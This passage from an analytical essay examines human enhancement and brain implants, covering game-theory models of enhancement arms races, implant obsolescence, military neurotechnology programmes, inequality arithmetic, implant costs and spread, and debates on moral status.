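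Ourda, Skoufa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 204 competitive athletes for *From Doping Intentions to Life Aspirations*. Those with stronger intentions to dope cared more about fame, wealth and image, and less about health and personal growth. The study measured intentions rather than drug use, and cannot show whether the desire for fame led to the intention. In *Racing Clean in a Tainted World* (Shelley, Thrower and Petróczi, 2021), 11 elite British runners who said they had never been tempted to dope explained that they competed for the satisfaction of finding out how good they could be, which a runner can have even if every rival improves.

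Sport exists to rank people, so athletes' motives may not tell us much about why an office worker would want a better memory. The evidence on cognitive enhancement mostly concerns what people approve of. Desmond cites a 2020 survey by Dinh, Humphries and Chatterjee, in which people were more likely to disapprove of enhancement that intensified competition. They were also more willing to accept enhancement for surgeons and pilots than for students. Desmond suspects that students would be less interested in stimulants such as Ritalin if their grades affected their future less. That is plausible, but some students may also want to understand their subject.

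None of these studies surveyed people about why they would want a brain implant, but the results make it reasonable to expect that many buyers would be thinking about how they compare with other people, even if the advertisements were about AI.

### Intelligence and jobs

Intelligence is harder to classify than height. Bostrom observes that most people would like to be a bit smarter even if it did not change their standing. Becoming smarter would also affect others, since a smarter person may take a job that a rival would otherwise have had, but will also pay more tax and perhaps be better company. Bostrom thinks governments should encourage people to enhance their intelligence if the benefits to others outweigh the harms.

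The balance depends heavily on what people do with the extra intelligence. If two opposing lawyers both become cleverer, neither has a better chance of winning, though the court might reach a fairer verdict. Two cancer researchers who both become cleverer, however, may find a cure sooner, and each one's success makes the other's work easier. Roache similarly points out that passengers and patients benefit when all pilots and surgeons stay alert.

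Education is partly positional, because a degree helps its owner get ahead of people without one, but students also learn things that are useful or interesting in themselves. Roache argues that banning cognitive enhancement in education would make sense only if education had no value beyond the competition for qualifications. In that case, the qualifications would be purely positional too, and there would be an equally good case for banning them. This is a good argument against treating all cognitive enhancement as a waste. But if a drug helped students cram for an exam and they forgot everything a week later, its benefit would still be almost purely positional.

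A job can matter as much as health to the person who might lose it. If 100 workers were competing for 60 jobs and each needed the wage to pay for food and medicine, an implant that made someone a stronger candidate would feel like a means of survival. But if all 100 got the same implant, 40 would still have no job, because the implant only affects who gets hired and doesn't create more jobs.

Shelley and colleagues note that a famous runner can earn $100,000 or more just for appearing in a major marathon. Many of the leading runners come from Kenya and Ethiopia, where average annual economic output per person in 2019 was $1,816 and $855. A $100,000 fee was worth about 55 years of that output in Kenya and 117 in Ethiopia. A runner who doped to escape poverty would have a far more sympathetic motive than one who wanted fame, but would still be taking the place of another runner who might be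 just as poor.

Enhancement gives workers as a group an absolute benefit if it increases the number of jobs. Suppose employers replacing people with AI would keep 60 of 100 workers without implants, but 90 with them. The implants would let 30 more people earn a living. This would work only if a person with an implant could add something that the AI cannot do alone. Even then, a government could protect the same people without brain surgery by paying them a decent income when they lost their jobs.

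### Whose survival?

The test is what happens when everyone has an enhancement, but the result depends on who counts as "everyone." Suppose one country gives its whole army an implant that makes soldiers react faster. That country may be safer, but if its enemy does the same, both lose the advantage. An enhancement that serves one nation's survival can therefore be positional for the world. By contrast, resistance to a deadly virus protects a person, a nation and the species at the same time.

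Survival of the species is also different from survival of the people now in it. If a small enhanced group outlived everyone else, humanity would in some sense have survived, but enhancement would not have protected most people. Advocates who say that "we" must enhance to survive need to explain whether they mean the species or the people now alive.

In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *We should embrace transhumanism; our survival could depend on it*, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan argues that people must enhance themselves to keep up with AI. He suggests technologies such as brain implants and compares humanity to an athlete who trains to stay competitive. A vaccine would suit his argument better, because an athlete's training works only while rivals improve less, and AI developers are improving their systems quickly.

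When people compete with AI rather than with each other, one person's implant does not cancel the advantage of another's. If AI stopped improving, giving everyone an implant might make humanity safer. But if AI keeps improving, implants would only give people more time, and would help humanity survive only if people used that time to achieve something lasting.

Solving alignment would be such an achievement because it would protect people whether or not they had implants. An implant that helped researchers solve it would pass the test, but only the researchers would need one. Musk's plan to spread power among billions of merged people, however, requires almost everyone to have an implant, and it works only if the AI layers keep acting in their users' interests. If the layers don't, an accountant who bought an implant to work faster might keep a job that would have gone to another accountant,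 but neither would be any safer from AI.

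## What happens when people and states compete to be enhanced?

If an accountant gets an implant and takes a colleague's job, the colleague has a reason to get one too. If the colleague does, neither has an advantage over the other, and both have had brain surgery. States face a similar choice when a rival starts enhancing its soldiers or workers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this competition leaves everyone worse off.

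### An arms race between parents

Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, uses two simple games to study genetic enhancement, and the arithmetic would be the same for implants. In one game, two couples each decide whether to use a therapy that would make their child taller. Height is a positional good, so each couple's result depends on what the other does. The numbers rank the outcomes for each couple, with costs and benefits combined:

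| | Couple B refrains | Couple B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Couple A refrains | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| Couple A enhances | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B refrains, A gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by refraining. If B enhances, A gets 0 by enhancing and −1 by refraining. A does better by enhancing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore enhance and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

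Parents can't escape this trap just by understanding it. Once other parents use the therapy, a couple has to pay for it just to stop their child falling behind, and pay again when a better one appears. Bognar adds that the race hurts poorer families more because they need the money more. Couples could promise each other not to use the therapy, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A ban could work because it changes the consequences of enhancing.

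Defenders of enhancement point out that rich parents already buy their children advantages such as private schooling, and few people want to ban that. Bognar agrees that it makes no moral difference whether an advantage comes from a school or a gene, but thinks a society can still have good reason to restrict anything that greatly increases inequality without enough benefit.

### How high costs could leave only a minority enhanced

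In the game about height, being left behind is the worst outcome. But if widespread enhancement did enough harm, some people might prefer being left behind to joining in. Bognar models this with the Hawk-Dove game. If neither of two people enhances, each gets ½. If only one enhances, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both enhance, each gets ½(1 − c), where c is the social cost of enhancement. This cost might come from fiercer competition, or from a loss of solidarity once people blame one another for weaknesses they could have removed.

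When c is 2, two people who both enhance get −½ each. Either of them would have done better by refraining and getting 0, so each wants to enhance only if the other doesn't. In a large population, imagine that people meet in random pairs and that a share p of them are enhanced. An enhanced person's average payoff is

p × ½(1 − c) + (1 − p) × 1

Someone who refrains gets 0 from meeting an enhanced person and ½ from meeting anyone else, which averages

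(1 − p) × ½

If enhancing paid better than refraining, more people would do it, and if it paid worse, fewer would. The share therefore settles where the two averages are equal. Doubling both gives p(1 − c) + 2(1 − p) = 1 − p, which simplifies to

p = 1/c

This result applies when c is above 1. A share cannot exceed 1, so at lower costs everyone enhances.

| Social cost, c | Share who enhance | Average payoff (0.5 if nobody enhanced) |
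|---|---|---|
| −1 | Everyone | 1 |
| 0 | Everyone | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 0.25 |
| 1 | Everyone | 0 |
| 2 | Half | 0.25 |
| 4 | A quarter | 0.375 |

When the cost c is below zero, enhancement does other people more good than harm, so everyone gains from it. When c is between 0 and 1, the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone enhances and is worse off. The average result is worst when c is 1, because the harm is large but not quite large enough to deter anyone. Above 1, the total harm falls as c rises because fewer people enhance.

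Random pairing produces an enhanced minority that is no better off on average than everyone else. When c is 4, enhanced and unenhanced people both average 0.375, because the enhanced sometimes meet each other and suffer heavy losses. Bognar's worry about inequality also depends on people starting out unequal. The rich and powerful are better able to risk enhancement and avoid its harms, so poorer people give way, and the rich get 1 while the poor get 0.

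Something similar happened with early modern medicine. By the early 1800s, the English royal family lived on average 12.5 years longer than the general population, because the elite could afford new remedies such as inoculation against smallpox. Ordinary people waited well over a century for much of the benefit. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with such a gap if it makes nobody worse off. Bognar replies that it does make some people worse off, because healthier people have an advantage in competing for the same jobs.

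The Hawk-Dove model tacitly assumes that people who refrain from enhancement avoid its harms, and this is the only reason severe harms discourage enhancement in the model. But a loss of solidarity would hurt everyone, enhanced or not. Since refraining would not protect anyone from it, each person would still do better by enhancing, and everyone would do so however severe the harm became. Many of the harms Bognar has in mind are of this kind, so they seem more likely to produce a universal arms race than a small enhanced elite. The price and risks of surgery are a better reason to expect that only a minority would get implants, because they fall on the person who has the surgery.

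### What if enhancement is more useful when everyone has it?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that many enhancements would have network effects, becoming more valuable to each user as more people had them. A telephone, for example, is useless if only one person has one. Buchanan thinks intelligence is partly like this, because large numbers of people with enhanced intelligence could accomplish things that a few of them, or a crowd of ordinary people, could not.

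Network effects lower c in Bognar's model, but they make everyone better off only if they outweigh the harm. If universal enhancement did harm worth 0.8, network benefits worth 1 would bring c down to −0.2, and everyone would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. Benefits worth 0.5 would leave c at 0.3, and everyone would get 0.35. Bognar replies to Buchanan that the size of the benefits is an empirical matter, which nobody can settle before knowing what the technology is like. The competitive harm also starts with the first users, while the network benefits arrive only when many people have the enhancement, and by then the rich may have moved on to something better.

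Whether a brain implant becomes more useful as more people get one depends on what it connects to. One that links its owner to a computer would be about as useful if nobody else had one, while one that lets people exchange thoughts might be very valuable to a million users. But strong network effects also put people who refuse at a disadvantage. If an office held its meetings by implant, an employee without one would miss them, even if that employee had been happy with the old meetings.

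### The enhanced rat race

Enhanced people might also lose out to people who were enhanced a few years later. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) starts from the experience of buying a phone or camera knowing that a better one will be out within months. Sparrow then asks what would happen if brains went out of date in the same way and their owners could not update them.

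If each year's implant made people 10% more capable than the previous year's did, someone who got the best implant at 20 would compete at 30 with 20-year-olds 2.6 times as capable, and at 45 with 20-year-olds almost 11 times as capable. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. In the rat race they would have two or three years, in their early twenties, and would have to work furiously then to prepare for decades of being outclassed.

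A person could end up competing without wanting to beat anyone. Someone might get a memory implant just to enjoy remembering more, and still lose their job to younger people with better memories. They might also spend years regretting that they didn't wait for the next model. Parents would face the same problem when choosing for a child. The longer they waited, the better the enhancement would be, but if they waited too long, the child could no longer get one. An obsolete implant could even be worse than none. Sparrow imagines someone who never learnt to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The implant then stops working because its maker has gone out of business.

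Network effects might not help much, because people with different generations of implant might be unable to use them together, and owners of an old model could lose out as everyone else switched to a new one. Sparrow concludes that it can be rational to accept such an enhancement when offered, and also to prefer that nobody be offered it.

The argument holds only if enhancement works well and keeps improving at roughly the pace of consumer electronics. If big improvements took decades, each generation would gradually overtake the last, much as happens now. The argument also requires that people cannot update their enhancements and that they go on competing for jobs and status. If younger people shared enough of the wealth they produced, their older neighbours might be better off than if enhancement had never existed.

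### Would implants go out of date?

Sparrow gives three reasons why implants might be hard to update. Surgery can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a better device would need. Many people could not afford a leading device more than once, and a government that wanted to keep everyone close to the latest technology would have to replace the whole population's implants every few years. And some implants may work only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood. Doctors recommend cochlear implants as soon as possible for children born deaf because the brain has to learn to interpret the signals.

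The worry about childhood does not apply to implants that read movement signals, because adults such as Neuralink's patients learn to use them quickly. It may still apply to devices that write unfamiliar information to the brain, which would be more like cochlear implants.

Surgeons can take implants out, as they did with Rita Leggett's seizure monitor and Phil Kennedy's electrodes. But this is much weaker evidence that people could keep upgrading their implants than several successful replacements in the same place would be. Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant in 2024, so nobody knows what replacing those electrodes every five years would do to a brain over a 40-year career. Electrodes destroy some neurons, so a healthy person would have good reason to keep an old set that still worked.

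But much of an implant can be improved without brain surgery. Deep brain stimulation patients have new battery units fitted in the chest, and people with cochlear implants can replace the external sound processor. Arbaugh's implant improved after Neuralink changed its software. Designers could avoid much obsolescence by keeping the electrodes simple and putting the fast-changing parts outside the brain. Sparrow wants designers to take this into account, and finds it hard to believe that people would accept implants that surgeons could not safely replace.

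The premise about speed also fails for implants, at least so far. New models arrive much more slowly than new phones because they have to go through clinical trials and regulatory review. If the ten-bit limit holds, newer electrodes would also give a healthy user little that the old ones didn't. That limit would make implants a poor way to keep up with AI, but it would also keep their owners from outclassing one another.

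Genetic enhancement fits Sparrow's argument better because nobody can repeat it after birth. Choosing among embryos would not cause much of a rat race, since even a far better genetic score would add only a few IQ points. Engineering genomes could cause one, because the same improvement in the score would add many more points. If the predicted gains from engineering are real, a child engineered a few years too early might face a large, permanent disadvantage.

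### Why a state's survival can depend on its rank

Sparrow's remedy is for citizens to agree on a ban, which their government could enforce because implants require licensed surgeons. But the government may itself be competing with other states.

A state cannot always live safely among stronger neighbours, because one of them may attack. In a simple model of war, a state's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Two states with a strength of 100 each have a 50% chance. If one uses enhancement to raise its strength to 120, its chance rises to 120/220, or about 55%, and its rival's falls to about 45%. If the rival does the same, both are back at 50% and have paid for the enhancement.

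Each government's fear of losing a war is enough to cause this, even if neither cares about prestige. An enhancement can therefore be vital to each state without benefiting humanity as a whole.

*Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies* (Haiden, 2022) describes a case in which two states could not both be secure. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded islands off the Finnish coast. Finland saw them as vital to its defence, and the Soviet Union could not credibly promise never to use them against it, so Finland refused and the Soviet Union invaded. A soldier's implant could pose the same problem, because a government could not prove that it would use the implant only for defence.

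Some military enhancements would still make both sides safer. If soldiers in every army were resistant to a natural disease, they would not spread it to civilians. Less tired soldiers might make fewer fatal mistakes. But it is easy to misjudge which enhancements do this. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025) suggests that troops with genetic immunity to a chemical or biological agent could keep fighting in contaminated areas. Such immunity is less defensive than it sounds, because it would also make it less risky for their own side to use the agent.

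### Could rival states agree to stop?

Haiden argues that no joint rules could restrain enhancement while states remain independent, because no authority above them could punish one for breaking an agreement. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. A government that banned enhancement would be in the position of the couple who refrain while the other couple enhances. Even governments that wanted a ban would therefore have a reason to let their own people evade it.

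Trust between individuals does not solve the problem. Haiden imagines a country that plans to make its soldiers tougher and switch off their empathy. A group of ethicists there wants to sabotage the plan, and a similar group in a hostile neighbouring country promises to do the same. Even if both groups are sincere, only one may succeed, and its country would then face soldiers without empathy.

Haiden considers treaties, the spread of democracy and shared moral norms, and finds all of them too weak. Countries are more tempted to cheat on a treaty when they could gain more from it, and those that lead in a technology have the least reason to sign. The Montreal Protocol got nearly every country to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but substitutes were already available. Democracies rarely fight each other, yet they still compete for trade, as the United States did with Japan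 while the two were allies. Norms can give way under pressure, as when American officials considered using nuclear weapons in the Korean War although a taboo against them was already forming.

The fear of retaliation that has helped prevent nuclear war also doesn't apply to enhancement. A government that launches a nuclear weapon can expect one in return, but enhancing workers or soldiers is not an attack, and Haiden compares it to investing in education. Other states would probably respond by enhancing their own people. Haiden concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement, and hopes that people will gradually feel enough solidarity across borders to create one, but concedes that nobody could flee a world state that became a dictatorship. Rafferty fears that brain implants could make a global dictatorship permanent, so a world state might be more dangerous than most of the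 enhancements it was meant to control.

The same reasoning would also predict that states could not ban biological weapons without a world government, but they agreed to do so in a 1972 convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, but most countries have not built such weapons. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, argues more generally that the logic of an arms race shows that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, but hardly anyone concludes that governments should publish nuclear weapon designs.

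Haiden could fairly answer that enhancement is harder to give up than a biological weapon because a cleverer workforce makes a country richer even in peacetime. However, trade is less of a contest than war. If one country's enhanced scientists find a cure or a cheaper battery, its trading partners can buy it. Some workers in those partner countries may lose their jobs, but the countries as a whole may still be better off. Economic rivalry is therefore a weaker reason than military rivalry to expect every state to enhance its people.

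Inspection would also be difficult. Davis and colleagues note that it is hard to monitor what a state does to its soldiers in laboratories. This is a serious problem when inspectors are looking for drugs, or for implants in a few dozen commandos. Operating on 100,000 soldiers would be much harder to hide, since it would take many surgeons and eventually produce many veterans whose head scans could show the implants.

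### What armed forces are doing

Several governments openly want to enhance healthy personnel. *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, announced a programme to build brain interfaces for "able-bodied" service members. DARPA wanted them to work without surgery, which would make them available to far more people. *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* set a target of a portable device with 16 channels, each able to read from and write to a separate spot in a tiny volume of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. Users might control drones, run cyber defences or handle several tasks at once with a computer's help.

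DARPA now lists the programme as complete. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* calls it secret, although DARPA announced it in a press release, and reports that the last update described tests on human subjects. It is unclear whether the military uses any of the results. The US Air Force has a more modest project under way. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million study of headphones with electrodes that might track service members' mental fitness. The headphones would monitor people rather than enhance them, and some scientists worry that the military will learn to collect such data faster than it learns to protect it.

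Chinese officers have written more ambitiously about joining people to machines. *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020) found that a commission under China's top military body was funding work on brain science and human enhancement. The commission's director had called a hybrid of human and machine intelligence "the highest form of future intelligence". Chinese military researchers had used scalp recordings to operate robots and drive vehicles, and had put implants in macaques. One researcher who hoped to network the brains of commanders and their units admitted that the technology was far from mature. *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement* (Wortzel, 2022) found that Chinese strategists discuss biotechnology and AI together, as ways to weaken enemy soldiers and to give their own an advantage.

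China's civilian research is substantial. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, identified 663 Chinese papers and 114 patents consistent with using BCIs to improve healthy minds. They judged the work comparable in sophistication to American and British research. But they counted papers that showed only a potential use for enhancement, so the total is better evidence of interest than of working devices. In March 2026 China made BCIs a core industry in its new five-year plan, according to Reuters' *China could see widespread use of brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026). Its official ethics guidelines are more cautious, though not binding. They recommend moderation in enhancing healthy people and warn that it could worsen inequality, according to the summary in CSET's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer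 Interface Research*.

None of this shows that China has enhanced troops. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, found no public evidence that China's military is fielding working BCIs, though the firm is generally alarmed about Chinese research.

Russia has less advanced technology, and Davis and colleagues think it is more likely to rely on drugs, since its military doctors have been more willing than others to use stimulants and painkillers, and its sports officials ran a doping programme. Davis and colleagues read President Putin's public remarks about genetically engineered soldiers as a sign that he might prefer global rules to a race.

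In February 2024, NATO defence ministers adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, which NATO (2024) describes as the first international one of its kind. It covers technologies that let people operate "beyond normal human limits or abilities", such as exoskeletons, treatments for fatigue and links between people and machines. The strategy requires explicit and informed consent, and forbids depriving people of their judgement or freedom of conscience. It treats reversibility as an important consideration, but not as a clear dividing line. It also commits the alliance to keeping a technological edge over its rivals, which could conflict with the requirement for consent. A pilot might freely agree to an implant today, but if rival pilots all had one, a pilot who refused could lose their career.

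Each side points to the other as a reason to go faster. NATO cites heavy Russian investment, and Kania describes Chinese strategists studying the American military in the hope of overtaking it. Davis and colleagues want the United States to make human enhancement as high a defence priority as cyberspace. They warn that China's looser ethics could give it a decisive lead, but acknowledge that scholars fear a race in which neither side dares fall behind. Their case is weak where they cite the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of embryos in 2018 as a sign of the country's permissiveness, because the Chinese government condemned him. A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can still start a race, because a government that waits for proof may act too late.

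Spending so far does not look like an all-out race. Davis and colleagues report that biotechnology received under 4% of DARPA's funding in 2024, and the Air Force's headphone study costs very little by military standards. Small Wars Journal's *Neurotechnology and the Transformation of War’s Human Domain* (2026), which summarizes a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, still describes military use of neurotechnology as potential.

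AI could change that by speeding up war. Al Emondi, who managed DARPA's programme, said that AI, unmanned systems and cyber operations might make conflicts unfold too quickly for people to manage with current technology. According to Battelle's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface*, he hoped that a brain interface would keep commanders "meaningfully involved". The interface might save the fraction of a second it takes to press a button, but commanders would still need time to understand what was happening. The advantage would also last only until the enemy's commanders had the same device. Both sides would then have to act sooner, with less time to notice that a warning was false.

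## Could a few enhanced people gain lasting power over everyone else?

A few enhanced people could gain lasting power only if everyone else was unable to copy them, or copied them too late, because neither side stays ahead for long once both have the same device. *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality* (Veit, 2018) quotes a 2007 passage in which Bostrom and Roache describe the worry that people with radically enhanced minds might gain vast advantages in income, planning and influence, and so form an elite with "socially significant amounts of power".

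### How a lead could feed itself

The rich would probably get enhancements first, because they can afford a new technology while it is still expensive. Erik Parens argued in 1998 that they would then use their enhancements to compete for still more resources. For example, an enhanced investor might earn more and spend some of the money on the next enhancement, while people who had borrowed to buy the first one were still repaying their loans.

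At this stage enhanced people would be rich, but they would still depend on others. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders and voters can raise taxes. An elite would be much harder to restrain if it no longer needed other people's cooperation, because each member could do the work of many people or owned machines that could.

The elite could then make its position permanent by controlling who else was enhanced. It might manage this without an outright ban, by holding the patents, lobbying for safety rules that only its own clinics met, or keeping the best version for itself. In *Transhumanism Should Focus on Inequality, Not Living Forever*, an opinion piece in Undark, the social scientist Jonathan Goodman argues that exploitative people who gain power arrange society to benefit themselves and their descendants. He thinks the billionaires who back enhancement are doing this now. That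 is a judgement about their motives, and someone who wants an implant may sincerely want others to have one too. But as Olson points out, some of the people who want brain chips for themselves or their children also run AI companies, so an enhanced elite might consist largely of people who are already powerful.

The process could also stall early. If implants add as little to a healthy person's abilities as the evidence so far suggests, the first buyers will have had brain surgery for almost no advantage. They will also have the oldest model. Vance notes that Noland Arbaugh's implant was by definition the worst that Neuralink would ever make. If replacing an old implant is risky, later buyers could overtake the first ones, as in Sparrow's rat race. Children can inherit engineered genes but not implants, so an elite that relied on implants would have to operate on each new generation.

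### Two groups that start equal

Suppose two groups have the same income per person, and one of them gets an enhancement that makes its income grow 3% a year faster. After ten years its members earn 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34, times as much as the others. If the second group then gets the same enhancement, both incomes grow at the same rate and the ratio stays where it is. The lasting lead is

lead = (1 + g)^D

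where g is the extra growth per year and D is the number of years the second group has to wait.

| Wait before the second group gets it | Lead if g is 3% | Lead if g is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.16 times | 1.28 times |
| 10 years | 1.34 times | 1.63 times |
| 20 years | 1.81 times | 2.65 times |
| 40 years | 3.26 times | 7.04 times |
| 100 years | 19 times | 132 times |

Doubling the wait squares the lead, so the lead depends heavily on how fast a technology spreads. If the technology spread steadily through the second group over 40 years, the average wait would be 20 years.

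The gap could keep growing even if the second group always waited the same time for each enhancement. If a new one came out every ten years, each added three percentage points to yearly income growth, and the second group always got it ten years late, that group would never be more than one enhancement behind. But after 50 years the first group would earn about four times as much, and the gap would still be widening.

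Even a large lead per person might not amount to control of a society. If the enhanced were 1% of the population and started with 1% of all income, and their income grew 3% a year faster than everyone else's, they would have about 4% of the total after 50 years, 16% after 100, and half after about 155. But if the same 1% started with a third of the total, they would reach half in about 23 years. Enhancement is therefore much more dangerous if the people who get it are already rich. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, criticises advocates of enhancement for neglecting this, and argues that existing economic and political structures will strongly influence how the technology develops.

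No enhancement has ever made a group's income grow 3% a year faster, so these figures show only what would follow if one did.

### The case that the gap would close

Veit argues that nobody has shown that cognitive enhancement increases inequality, and that it might reduce it. Veit's example is modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders that some healthy people take to stay alert. It seems to help highly able people less than others, and may even make the most able perform worse. If everyone took it, their abilities would probably become more equal. But one mild drug is a poor guide to what a powerful implant would do. An implant might give the most help to people who already had the education and contacts to use it.

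Veit's economic argument is stronger. If an enhancement raises earnings enough to repay its price, banks will lend people the money for it, as they do for education. If it doesn't, it is a bad investment and won't create an elite.

Loans would spread a moderately expensive enhancement widely, but they would do little to spread a very expensive one. Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 a year buys a $50,000 implant that makes their income grow 3% a year faster. The extra income would cover the price within eight years, leaving aside interest, so a bank might well lend the money. If the implant cost $1 million, the same worker would need about 31 years, while someone earning $1 million a year would need only eight.

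Veit also expects some employers would pay, as they now pay for training courses, but an employer's implant might come with conditions. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who has written a book on freedom of thought, warns in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) that an implant connected to a work computer could help people type faster and also record whether their minds were wandering. Farahany doubts the public would tolerate employers punishing people based on those records. Still, an implant could make an employee both more capable and easier to control.

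People without an enhancement could also benefit from it, for example from cures that enhanced scientists find. Veit adds that even a 10% rise in productivity could make a large difference over time. These benefits could easily outweigh the harm of a wider income gap. But they might not prevent an elite from forming, because people can become healthier and richer while losing their say in how they are governed.

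If loans, employers and falling prices were not enough, governments could pay for poorer people's enhancements, which Veit supports. Veit compares enhancement to education, where governments already try to offset the advantages of richer children. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since those children still have an advantage after generations of public schooling. Advocates of enhancement disagree about such funding. Thomas describes a libertarian wing, often associated with Silicon Valley, that stresses each person's right to upgrade themselves, and a "techno-progressive" wing that wants the benefits widely shared.

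### What an implant costs

No brain-computer interface implant is on sale in the United States, so estimates of the price come mainly from Neuralink's business plans. The company told investors that by 2031 it aimed to implant 20,000 people a year and bring in at least $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). That is about $50,000 per person. Its 2029 target in the same report, 2,000 operations and $100 million in revenue, implies the same price.

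Older figures suggest that the price could fall. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* (Becker's Spine Review) cites a 2023 estimate that each operation would cost $10,500 in examinations, parts and labour, and that insurers would be charged about $40,000. Some of the difference would have to cover years of research, but competitors could probably narrow the gap. All these figures are for patients. Healthy buyers would probably have to pay for the operation themselves, since insurers have little reason to fund enhancement.

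Published fees in China are much lower. Hubei province capped the charge for implanting a BCI at 6,552 yuan (about $900) and for removing one at 3,139 yuan, according to CGTN (2025). The cap probably doesn't cover the device itself. In GMT8 Press' *Brain-machine interfaces can treat Parkinson's disease* (2026), the general manager of a Chinese device company said implant surgery costs from tens of thousands of yuan to 300,000 yuan (about $41,000). The top of that range is not far below Neuralink's figure.

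China has begun public provision of BCIs, but only for patients. Beijing added BCI procedures to its public insurance, starting with a few hospitals, according to a Caixin Global summary (2026). Shanghai created standard charges for them, but Shanghai Healthcare Security Administration's *关于本市试行脑机接口相关医疗服务价格项目的通知* (2025) excluded them from the city's basic medical insurance for now. Governments that want to make implants affordable can therefore do so soon after approving them. It is much less certain that they would do this for healthy people.

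### How fast could implants spread?

Consumer electronics can spread within a decade. About a third of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011, and about four-fifths did by 2019. Roughly half had one within six years of the first iPhone. If an enhancement spread that fast and raised its first users' earnings by an extra 3% a year, they would end up earning about 19% more than people who waited six years.

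Implants have spread much more slowly. US regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, and the worldwide total reached a million only in about 2021, although hundreds of millions of people have serious hearing loss. Ordinary people in England waited more than a century to get much of the benefit of early modern medicine. Over a 100-year wait, a 3% advantage that compounded annually would grow into a 19-fold lead.

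BCIs are at a far earlier stage. Fewer than 200 people worldwide have had one implanted, according to Peel, Bott and Cookson in *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»*. Neuralink is well behind its own schedule. In 2023 it planned a total of 117 operations from 2024 through 2026, Becker's Spine Review reported, but in November 2026 Forlini put the number of people using the implant at about 26. The 2023 plan was for 22,204 operations by 2030, while a later plan described by Tech Digest was for 10,000 a year by then. Forlini reports that people in the industry expect merging minds with machines to take decades.

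Even at 20,000 operations a year, Neuralink would need well over a century to implant 1% of American adults. Other companies would also supply implants. Peel and colleagues report that BCI companies raised more than $1 billion in 2026, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined, and that about a dozen Chinese companies are working on surgical implants. Devices that are easier to fit could also spread faster. Synchron, a competitor that had implanted 15 people by November, makes a device that can be fitted without opening the skull.

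Some people would refuse an implant even if it were free. Social Capital, an investment firm, cites a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 78% of people did not want a brain chip to help them process information. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society. People who refused implants might change their minds if their colleagues got them and were then promoted, but by then they would already be behind.

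Surgical implants therefore seem likely to spread over decades, more like cochlear implants than phones, which would be long enough for a strong advantage to compound. However, most of the first few thousand users would be patients, and rich healthy people would have little reason to buy an implant until a company showed that it helped healthy people.

### Could enhanced people have greater rights?

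An elite might also claim that its members matter more than other people. Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right, which affects how others may treat it. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a sheep. Philosophers disagree about whether a radically enhanced person could rank above an ordinary person in the same way.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhanced people would have a higher moral status than everyone else. He treats personhood as a threshold. On the account he favours, a being is a person if it can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. People differ greatly in how well they do this, but those who do it better don't have more rights. Buchanan expects the same to be true of enhanced people, who would be persons with greater abilities. He adds that nobody has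 described what a higher threshold would be like.

Agar (2012) replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that the threshold might matter only for moderate differences. A language school may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a much better student belongs in the advanced one. Similarly, all humans today might have equal moral status, while a radically enhanced being might have more. Agar thinks people's inability to describe the higher level is unsurprising. If it depends on a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, and would already have the higher status.

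He also offers a positive argument, which starts from the three levels of moral status people already recognise: rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. The ability to reason has no obvious upper limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if there were no fourth level above the human range. The weakness of this argument is that each known level involves a new kind of ability. Animals have feelings, which rocks lack, and persons can also take responsibility for their actions, but someone who reasons much better than other people just has more of an ability that everyone already has.

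Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, gives another argument in Agar's favour, from the philosopher Stan Husi. If losing enough of the ability to reason can lower a being's moral status, it seems odd that gaining more could never raise it. Many thresholds work this way, though. Someone who drives badly enough fails the driving test, but a superb driver gets the same licence as everyone else who passes.

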